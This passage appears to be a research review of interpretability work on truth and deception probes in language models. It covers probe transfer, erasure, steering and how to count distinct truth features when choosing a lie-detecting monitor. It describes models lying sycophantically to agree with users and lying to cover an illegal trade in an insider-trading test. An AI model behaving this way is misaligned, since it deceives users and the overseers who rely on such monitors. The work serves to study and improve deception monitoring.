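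The angle between two directions also poorly predicted how well one would work on the other's questions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, choosing answers with the ARC direction was 20 percentage points more accurate on MMLU biology than choosing by the model's own probabilities, even though the ARC and MMLU directions were nearly perpendicular. The MMLU direction gave no improvement, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to the small, noisy set of examples used to derive it.

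The separation was clearer on TruthfulQA, where the ARC direction improved accuracy by 5 points and TruthfulQA's own direction improved it by 41. Many of the wrong answers in TruthfulQA are popular misconceptions, so a direction that partly tracks common belief could work on science questions and fail on TruthfulQA. Alternatively, TruthfulQA's correct answers may have a recognisable style. *How High Is 0.6?* found that wording alone predicted truth with close to chance accuracy on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, and the same check on TruthfulQA would test this explanation.

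### The case for shared directions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple statements and tested them on other forms of text. They first checked that the probes weren't creating the truth direction themselves. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, the probes had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals. With the trained weights, the AUROC was 1.0.

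Bao and colleagues then trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting an AUROC above 0.5 as success. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. They concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the model rather than the probe.

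This threshold is lenient, because a probe that guesses would pass on about half the topics. The choice of layer could also produce some of the trend. Bao and colleagues probed each model at a single layer, the 12th or 13th in the smaller ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that in Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities classified negated ones almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10, but correctly in the middle layers. If weaker models need more layers to separate truth from negation, a probe at layer 12 might fail in them even though a probe at a later layer would work.

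The results on questions are better evidence for a shared feature. In Llama-3.1-8B, the statement probes also worked on exam questions, trivia, questions about a given passage, and summaries of news articles. On MMLU they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself, which would be surprising if exam answers and simple statements had separate truth features. Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter the model's trivia answers. Accuracy was 55% for all the answers and 64% for the 80% that the probe kept, so only about 20% of the discarded answers were correct.

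Probes can also transfer well because their training and test data share a format. *Rift* (2026) trained deception probes on geography, science or history in Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested each on the other two subjects. All six AUROCs were 1.000, but *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template shared by every lie in the data. A shared format is less likely to explain the transfer that Bao and colleagues found, because their training statements and test questions had different formats.

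### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model can have some truth directions that work for every kind of truth, some that work for only one, and some that work for a few related kinds.

To test this, they assembled statements about five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset. For each of the other kinds, they used Gemini 3 Pro to generate about 1,200 statements, half true and half false, and removed poor ones by hand.

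They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then repeated the questions, adding a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. The matching honest example had the same biography and question, but the user preferred the model's original answer.

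In the second dataset, called expectation-inverted lying, the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" precedes true and false statements. The user therefore expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as a lie.

On Llama-3.3-70B, each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two datasets of lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A single probe trained on all the data did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe.

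The plain cosine again predicted transfer poorly. It was near zero for most pairs, including definitional and empirical truth, even though the transfer AUROC for that pair was 0.99. The covariance-weighted cosine predicted transfer far better.

Training a model to act as an assistant seems to separate sycophancy from the other kinds of truth. Probes trained on the fictional, logical, empirical and definitional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the chat version. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights, so it partly depends on how the probe is fitted.

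### Failed transfer can hide a shared direction

Earlier work treated a probe's failure to transfer as evidence that no shared direction exists. Ying and colleagues object that a shared direction may exist even if the probe didn't find it. Suppose the first number of an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 1 if the statement is what the prompt calls for and −1 if it isn't. After a neutral prompt, true statements are at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), so the difference of means gives the probe (1, 1). After an instruction to be dishonest, true statements are at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1). The probe outputs zero for both, although the direction (1, 0) separates true from false statements after either prompt.

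The objection is therefore sound, but the shared direction in this example gives false statements the high score after the instruction to be dishonest, so it doesn't track truth. Ying and colleagues' joint probe must do the same to succeed on the expectation-inverted data, so it can't be tracking literal truth alone. The AUROC of 0.28 also fits this account, because a probe trained on those reversed labels will rank ordinary statements backwards if it still picks up some literal truth.

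### Joint training can add separate features together

A joint probe can also succeed when there is no shared feature. Suppose factual truth appears only in the first number of an activation and sycophancy only in the second. The second number is zero for factual statements, and the first is zero for replies to a user's opinion. Neither separate probe, (1, 0) or (0, 1), transfers to the other dataset, but their sum, (1, 1), classifies both perfectly. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility when they suggest that a general direction may be a "superposition" of specific ones.

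*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* provides evidence that such a sum can work in practice. A probe made by adding the weights of seven separately trained probes performed about as well as a single probe trained on all seven tasks, and both were only slightly worse than the task-specific probes. The paper argues that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another when added. But adding probes that shared a direction would strengthen that direction, so the result is also consistent with a shared direction.

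Leaving one kind of data out of the joint training would better distinguish a shared truth feature from a sum of specific ones. A probe that uses a shared feature should still work on the left-out kind, whereas a sum of specific features would have no term for it. Probes trained on factual statements transfer weakly to sycophancy, which favours separate features. But those probes were trained only on neutral prompts, and a probe trained on everything except sycophancy would have a better chance of finding a shared direction.

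Another control is to reverse the labels for some datasets and retrain the joint probe. In the example with separate features, the probe (1, −1) fits reversed sycophancy labels perfectly. If both datasets had only a single shared truth feature, no linear probe could fit one set of labels and the reverse of the other. The expectation-inverted data are a partial version of this control because their labels reverse literal truth. The joint probe still fitted them, so its accuracy is weak evidence for a single truth feature.

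Another useful test is to erase the feature for one dataset and then run the original joint probe without retraining it. The probe should fail only on that dataset if it is a sum, but on every dataset if it reads one shared feature.

### Erasing one kind of truth at a time

Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific directions by applying INLP in stages, which they call stratified INLP. They first removed directions found on all the datasets together, then directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, and finally trained probes on each dataset separately. The first general direction's accuracy across the datasets ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, a test in which a model may lie to cover up an illegal trade. Each final probe was accurate on its own dataset but mostly near chance on the others.

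The failure to transfer is more informative than the number of rounds. If truth moved the activations by the same vector in every dataset, removing the same directions everywhere would leave the same difference between true and false statements in each. A probe that used this remaining difference would then work on other datasets too, unless they were much noisier. The failure therefore suggests that the datasets contain different signals.

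Some of those signals may come from how the statements were written. Gemini 3 Pro made the false statements by altering true ones, often by adding "not" or changing a number, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that generated data may contain misleading cues. A classifier trained only on the wording could show how much these cues contribute. The paper also doesn't establish how many directions there are. The main text lists 14 shared directions before the dataset-specific ones, while the appendix gives 22 in one place and 21 in another.

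Ying and colleagues also used LEACE to erase one kind of truth, then trained new probes on all the datasets. Accuracy fell to chance on the erased kind, but probes trained on the other kinds still worked almost perfectly on the kind they were trained on. However, these probes now transferred well to some kinds and failed completely on the rest. This uneven transfer is Ying and colleagues' main evidence for directions that only some kinds of truth share.

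If two kinds of truth moved the activations by exactly the same vector, erasing one would erase the other too. That probes could still read the other kinds after one was erased therefore suggests that the vectors differ, but sampling error can also leave a label readable, as it did in Jin and colleagues' simulation. To check for this, one could split the data for a single kind of truth in half, erase that kind using the first half and train a new probe on the second. If that probe also worked almost perfectly, survival after erasure would be weak evidence of separate features.

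### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues used 1,024 factual questions to test the causal effect of their directions on Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the difference in log-probability between the two. They then added −2 times each direction at layer 15.

The specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small. If the correct answer is four times as likely as the wrong one, a change of 0.05 makes it 4.2 times as likely, and a change of −0.07 makes it 3.7 times as likely. The effects were larger, about 0.10 and −0.11, when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer.

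Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction can be read from the model without affecting its answers. The negative result doesn't establish this, because the general direction changed the answers at least as much as the specific directions did on average. Reversing the sign of a small step should roughly reverse its effect. Effects this small also need the control with random directions of the same length.

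The questions also favoured the specific directions, because many of these came from factual datasets, while the general direction had to fit sycophancy as well. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more. That would make sense if the general direction were partly a sum of more specific ones. These would have to be other directions, such as the probes trained on each dataset before any directions were removed, because stratified INLP makes the specific directions in this experiment orthogonal to the general one.

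### How far the study designs explain the conflict

The studies differ in what they label and where they read the activations.

| Study | What the probe predicts | Layer | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* | Whether the model's own answer is correct | Last, or 75% of the way through | Final or next to final |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Which supplied answer is correct | 56–70% of the way through | Final |
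| Bao and colleagues | Whether a statement or answer is true | 12 or 13 in small models, 33 of 80 in large ones | Final |
| Ying and colleagues | Whether a statement is true or a reply is honest | 33 of 80 in the main model | Average over the reply |
| *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* | Whether a statement is true | All | Final |

The papers' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Even the paper that argues for orthogonal directions found that probes transferred well among its three collections of general facts. The results conflict mainly on mathematics, specialised questions and lies.

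The choice of label probably explains part of the failure to transfer. A probe that predicts whether a model's own answer is correct can rely on how hard the question looks. The cues for difficulty could be an obscure name in trivia and a long chain of calculations in mathematics. These cues would transfer poorly even if the model had a single feature for the truth of statements. Pairing each question with both a correct and an incorrect answer removes them, because the question is then the same for both labels. Repeating the seven-task experiment with such pairs would show how much of the failure remains.

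The choice of layer also matters, but it can't explain the whole conflict. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* used six tasks about cities and three about arithmetic. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes could detect the truth of simple statements about cities in early to middle layers but needed later layers for arithmetic. At layer 25 of 32, a probe trained on equations such as 37 + 15 = 52 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities. Mathematics and general facts can therefore share a direction, at least for easy problems. The seven-task study found nearly orthogonal directions at a similar depth, so the difference probably comes from the label or the difficulty of the problems.

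Probes transferred poorly once the model had to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on counting how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so some information about truth was present. Probes trained on harder arithmetic did poorly even on that same task. In such cases the model may not have worked out the answer clearly enough for any truth probe to succeed, so failed transfer is weak evidence of how many truth features the model has.

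Changing the prompt can also make two probes nearly orthogonal, even when the statements, labels and layer stay the same. The paper compared bare statements about cities with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". The probe directions for the two versions were almost orthogonal, whereas prompts with differently worded instructions gave similar directions. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference, but removing the word "Answer" brought the direction close to the one for bare statements. The probe may therefore be detecting the model's preparation to answer. Adding a meaningless sentence before the statement also changed the direction, but less.

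The prompt format may also contribute to the failures on sycophantic lying. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used identical templates for sycophancy and factual lying, then ranked a model's attention heads by their contribution to each. In Llama-3.3-70B, 47 of the top 72 heads were the same for both, 46 times as many as expected by chance. The paper attributes an earlier report of limited overlap to differences in prompt format. Shared heads make complete separation less likely, but they don't prove a shared feature, because one head can carry several features.

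In Ying and colleagues' data, an honest and a sycophantic reply could differ only in the letter of the chosen answer. Their probes averaged the activations over the whole reply, which could dilute that difference. A simple control would use the same questions and reply format but leave out the user's opinion, and give the right letter in half the replies and the wrong letter in the rest. If a probe trained on factual statements also failed on this control, the format would be enough to explain its failure on the sycophantic replies. If it succeeded on the control but failed on the sycophantic replies, that would be much better evidence that the model represents sycophantic lying separately from factual truth.

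## Combining the measures and counting the candidates

No single comparison can settle whether two truth probes read the same feature, but the comparisons have different weaknesses, so it is safer to use several. The procedure below combines the methods described so far, starting with the one that takes the least work. It is not an established standard, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

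1. Use labelled statements to align the signs, so that a high score means "true" for every probe.
2. Refit each probe several times and measure how similar the refits are.
3. Correlate the candidates' outputs on ordinary statements.
4. Compare their answers on separating inputs.
5. Test whether one candidate's output improves predictions made from the other's.
6. Erase what one candidate reads, check whether the other still works, and then swap them.

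The third step rarely separates two accurate probes, because both track the label, but it catches mistakes such as a flipped sign. The fourth and fifth steps usually need new labels, and the sixth requires running the language model with altered activations.

### The refit baseline

The refit baseline is the similarity between repeated fits of the same probe on resampled data or from new random seeds. Research on sparse autoencoders shows how much it can vary. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, and researchers often treat each direction as a feature. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a dictionary of only 15 directions from five different seeds and found an average cosine of 0.886 between paired directions from different runs. Larger dictionaries are less stable. In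 *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of directions had a match in a second run when the dictionary had 512 directions, compared with 54.5% when it had 32,768. A fixed standard for "the same direction" would therefore be too strict in some settings and too lenient in others.

For truth probes, a baseline based on outputs is better than one based on angles. Ying and colleagues estimated that their 8,192-dimensional activations had fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Refits of a probe could differ in thousands of the remaining dimensions and still give nearly the same outputs, so even a very stable probe could have a low plain-cosine baseline.

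An average over refits can also hide two groups, as in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with Alice. Suppose that 25 refits track truth and 25 track Alice's opinion, with correlations of 0.95 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. The average over all pairs is 0.52, so a candidate that correlated with the refits at 0.5 would seem to match them, even though the refits track two different features. Looking at the whole distribution avoids this mistake. For example, when Schouten and Bloem fitted 30 CCS probes to EntailmentBank, a dataset of science questions, the median accuracy was 93% and the best was 94%, but the worst was 48%.

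### Correcting a correlation for noise

If a probe's outputs change from one refit to the next, this noise lowers its correlation with every other probe, including probes that read the same feature. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction in 1904:

r_corrected = r_observed / √(ρ_A ρ_B)

Here ρ_A and ρ_B are the reliabilities of the two probes. A probe's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores across statements that would reappear after a refit. The correlation between two refits estimates this share.

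Suppose refits of one probe correlate at 0.9, refits of another at 0.8, and the two probes correlate with each other at 0.8. The corrected correlation is 0.8/√0.72 = 0.94. The denominator, 0.85, is the highest correlation we would expect between two probes this noisy, so the observed 0.8 is close to a match. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the same kind of ceiling to compare image models with human ratings, and estimates each model's reliability from independently trained copies.

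If only one of the two measurements is noisy, the formula uses only that measurement's reliability. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) compared an image model, which always gives the same output for the same image, with brain recordings that had a reliability of 0.732. The correction raised the correlation between the two from 0.390 to 0.390/√0.732 = 0.456.

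The formula also works for cosines between noisy directions. If all of Armstrong and colleagues' directions for Llama-3.1-8B were equally noisy, dividing the largest cosine between them by the estimated ceiling would give about 0.10/0.35 = 0.29, nearly three times the reported value but still far from 1.

The correction removes only noise that changes between refits. The probes with outputs 2y + e₁ and 2y + e₂ correlate at 0.8. If e₁ and e₂ come from the activations, every refit will reproduce them. The reliabilities will then be close to 1, and the correction will leave 0.8 almost unchanged. A corrected correlation below 1 therefore doesn't prove there is a second feature.

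The two probes' errors must also be independent. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) found that two scores for how hard an image is to classify had errors correlated at 0.28 when they came from the same training run. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 inflated the estimate by 0.15. For truth probes, independence means fitting the two candidates on separate samples of statements before correlating them.

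The correction becomes unstable when the reliabilities are low. An observed correlation of 0.15 becomes 0.75 if we estimate both reliabilities at 0.20, but an impossible 1.5 if we estimate them at 0.10. Li and Ni used two training runs to correct the correlation within each class of CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes. The result fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They also proved that the mean squared error of the corrected correlation can be infinite even if separate runs supply the correlation and the reliabilities, because an estimated reliability can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

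They correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divide by upper confidence bounds on the reliabilities, which makes the correction smaller. In simulations with 50 items and a reliability of 0.2, the method made no correction in 87% of runs. With 500 items, it usually made the correction and more than halved the mean squared error, from 0.105 to 0.048. On all 50,000 training images, it raised the correlation between the two difficulty scores from 0.64 to 0.88, although the true correlation is unknown. If truth probes fail the significance test, the best response is to fit them on more statements.

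### Four invented probes

Suppose researchers have four probes, A, B, C and D, each 97% accurate on plain facts. They write 400 separating inputs that cross truth with common belief, making the two unrelated. The table compares B, C and D with A. Its first column of numbers shows how a refit of A would do. All the numbers are invented.

| Result | Refit of A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output correlation with A, plain facts | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
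| Opposite answers to A, plain facts | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Output correlation with A, separating inputs | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Opposite answers to A, separating inputs | 4% | 4% | 50% | 4% |
| Accuracy at predicting common belief, together with A | 50% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| Accuracy on its own feature after erasing truth at an earlier layer | 52% | 53% | 96% | 53% |
| Model answers changed by steering (random direction: 1%) | 40% | 39% | 25% | 1% |
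| Verdict | Baseline | Same candidate as A | Distinct feature | Depends on the purpose |

In every test, B matches A as closely as a refit of A does, so we have no reason to count B as a separate feature. But the tests show only that A and B are alike in whether they read truth or common belief.

C is a distinct feature, even though it is indistinguishable from A on plain facts. It disagrees with A on half the separating inputs, and its answers there follow common belief. Adding C's output to A's doesn't help predict truth, which A already predicts, but it raises accuracy at predicting common belief from 50% to 97%. The test of conditional gain should therefore measure improvement in predicting the rival feature as well as truth.

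Pooling the two kinds of statement could have hidden this difference if few of the statements were separating inputs. Li and Ni describe a similar problem with rankings of language models. Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.8 percentage points below Llama-3.2-3B on a science test when the prompt contained no solved examples, but 16.6 points above it when the prompt contained two. They found 16 such reversals across four benchmarks, and averaging the two settings produced a single winner in 15 of them. They recommend deciding before the analysis which conditions to average over and which to report separately. For truth probes, it makes sense to average over seeds and resampled data and report each kind of statement separately.

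D gives the same answers as A on both kinds of statement and loses its accuracy when truth is erased, so the language model probably computes D from the information that A reads. But steering along D has no more effect than steering in a random direction, so later layers seem to ignore D. By the definitions used for truth probes so far, A and D are redundant encodings of one feature. Someone might still have good reasons to count D separately, or not to count it at all.

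### Different purposes can need different counts

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who interpret language models should state which explanations they can't tell apart with their evidence. They call such a set an equivalence class and note that it depends on the available tests. For example, a magnetised iron filing and an unmagnetised one look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, A and D give the same answers, and only an intervention distinguishes them.

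Joshi and colleagues also propose that tasks differ in how precisely researchers must recover a model's representation. Classification only requires recovering the activations up to an affine map (an invertible linear map plus a shift), because this preserves which groups a linear probe can separate. Steering may require finding the right subspace for a concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge may require finding the right individual dimensions. They present this as a research direction and leave open how much precision steering needs in practice. The idea extends naturally to counting truth probes, though they don't discuss it.

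For monitoring, two probes are interchangeable if they classify all the relevant inputs the same way. *Diversify and Disambiguate* uses a similar definition, treating classifiers as equivalent if they make the same prediction for every input in an unlabelled dataset. A, B and D then form one group and C forms another, so the count is two. For steering, two directions are interchangeable if they have the same effect on the model. A and B then form one group, C forms a second, and D, which has no effect and so can't replace A, forms a third.

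Two probes can also count as the same feature for steering but as different features for monitoring. In the earlier example, (1, 0) and (1, 3) steered the model identically but could give different answers as probes. The steering count can therefore be higher or lower than the monitoring count.

The opposing view is that a direction is a feature of the model only if the model uses it. Joshi and colleagues come close to this view when they say that an accurate probe shows that a concept is decodable but doesn't justify the claim that the model represents it. On this view D isn't a feature, so the question of whether it is the same feature as A doesn't arise. A good argument for the view is that a probe could read dates even from an untrained model. There is also no obvious reason why further training would keep D aligned with truth if the model doesn't use it, so in practice a monitor built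 on D might stop working without warning.

But requiring causal use makes the count depend on experiments that are hard to interpret. D might have no effect because the steps were too small or because other parts of the model compensated. Even A's strong effect doesn't fully meet the requirement. Joshi and colleagues note that a successful intervention shows one way to change the output, but the model may normally use another. And D would still work as a lie detector today even if we didn't count it as a feature. It seems better to report that D reads truth and has no detected effect than to make its status depend on how we define a feature.

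Neel Nanda and colleagues took a more pragmatic position in December 2025, arguing that interpretability researchers should judge methods by their success on well-chosen proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. C illustrates their point, because it is as accurate as A on plain facts but wrong about popular misconceptions. Even a count made for a particular purpose therefore needs inputs that separate the probes and resemble the cases in which someone will use them.

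### Why a threshold gives unstable counts

With many candidates, the obvious way to count is to choose a threshold and treat any two probes whose outputs correlate above it as the same. This can produce contradictions. Suppose three other probes, P, Q and R, have correlations of 0.9 between P and Q and 0.9 between Q and R. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and 0.9 corresponds to about 25.8 degrees. P and R can therefore be up to 51.7 degrees apart, which is a correlation of

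0.9 × 0.9 − √(1 − 0.9²) × √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62

With a threshold of 0.85, P counts as the same feature as Q, and Q as the same feature as R, but P and R count as different features. In a chain of five probes with the same spacing, the correlation between the first and last would be −0.23. Requiring identical answers would avoid this problem, because if P always agrees with Q and Q always agrees with R, then P always agrees with R. But real probes almost never agree exactly.

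Clustering rules resolve the contradiction in different ways. Single linkage joins two groups if any member of one is close enough to any member of the other, so it puts P, Q and R together and counts one candidate. Complete linkage requires every pair in a group to be close enough, so it counts two, and a tiny change in the data could decide whether Q is grouped with P or R. For choosing a monitor, complete linkage is safer because it never groups two probes whose similarity is below the threshold. The refit baseline is a natural threshold, but it needs some allowance for chance. Eight candidates make 28 pairs, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly separate one or two pairs on average even if all eight candidates were the same.

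The effective rank avoids choosing a threshold. To calculate it, we take the matrix of correlations between the outputs of n candidates, divide its eigenvalues by n to get shares p₁, …, pₙ that add up to 1, and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The result is 1 if all the outputs are perfectly correlated and n if they are all uncorrelated. For P, Q and R it is 1.46, which reflects that they don't clearly form either one group or two.

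Effective rank can also reveal a shared subspace that pairwise matching misses. For example, one fit might give the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If the activations vary equally in all directions, every correlation between a direction from one fit and a direction from the other has an absolute value of 0.71. Pairwise matching with a threshold of 0.8 would count four candidates, but the effective rank is 2 because all four directions lie in one plane.

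In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found something similar in 96 sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 with different seeds. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. Many directions reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Together, though, the directions in this smaller group covered similar subspaces in different runs. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs produced different axes for the same region. Some overlap was unavoidable because these subspaces had an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, and two subspaces that large must share some directions. But their simulation with known features also recovered the subspace without recovering the individual features, which supports their explanation.

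Effective rank has its own weaknesses as a count. Its value depends on which statements are used. If all pairs of the four invented probes correlate at 0.94 on plain facts, the effective rank is 1.3, the same as for four refits of A. On the separating inputs, where C is uncorrelated with the other three, it is 2.0. Copies also distort it. Three perfect copies of one probe and one unrelated probe have an effective rank of 1.75, while 99 copies and one unrelated probe have an effective rank of 1.06, although both sets contain two candidates. Because effective rank counts dimensions, a single feature that needs two directions, such as the day of the week, can contribute more than 1. It works best as a check on clustering, once obvious duplicates have been removed.

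### What a wrong count costs

The number of candidates matters partly because it affects how many trusted labels someone needs to choose a probe. Suppose one of eight candidates is always correct, and four answer "true" to a statement while the other four answer "false". A single error-free label eliminates four. A second label that splits the remaining candidates evenly leaves two, and a third leaves one. Twenty candidates would need at most five labels if each split is as even as possible. But if only one candidate disagrees with the rest on each statement, eight candidates could need seven labels.

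More labels are necessary if the labels or the right probe can be wrong. Suppose two candidates remain, we label m statements on which they disagree, and the right candidate matches each label with a probability of 90%, independently. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to fall from its expected value, gives

P(the right candidate matches at most half the labels) ≤ exp(−2m(0.9 − 0.5)²) = exp(−0.32m)

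This is below 5% when m is 10, so ten labels are enough for 95% confidence. The inequality overestimates the number needed here, since an exact calculation gives 97% confidence with three labels.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* extends the argument to N candidates. If the best candidate is more accurate than the second best by Δ, and we accept a probability δ of choosing wrongly, it is enough to label

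m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

randomly chosen inputs. Suppose again that there are eight candidates, every statement splits them four against four, and the right one matches 90% of the labels. If the splits are varied enough, any two candidates disagree on four-sevenths of the statements, so Δ is 0.8 × 4/7 = 0.46. The formula then asks for 56 labels for 95% confidence, compared with three when nothing can go wrong. This bound is also cautious. In one of the paper's image experiments, a single label on a disputed input was enough to choose the better of two classifiers.

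Counting A, B and D as three candidates could waste some of these labels on choosing among them, even though their few disagreements are only noise. It can also create false confidence. In a majority vote of the four invented probes, A, B and D would outvote C three to one, which looks like independent confirmation but is one feature counted three times. If C had been the one with copies, the same vote would have favoured common belief.

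Undercounting can mean that nobody finds the right feature. *Diversify and Disambiguate* tested this with images made of four small pictures, all of which predicted the label in the training data. On images where the four pictures no longer coincided, the better of two classifiers reached 66.5% accuracy on the house-number picture, and the best of four reached 75.1%. If someone building a truth monitor treats A and C as one candidate and picks either at random, there is an even chance that the monitor will track common belief. That monitor would classify nearly every popular misconception as true, but ordinary testing would not reveal the problem because the monitor would still be 97% accurate on plain facts.

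For monitoring, undercounting is usually the worse mistake, because an extra candidate often requires only a few more labels, while a missing one can cause errors that nobody notices. So it makes sense to keep doubtful candidates separate until someone has labelled the statements on which they disagree. A paper that claims to have found several truth features in a model should instead merge candidates unless there is good evidence that they differ, because overcounting would make its main claim false.
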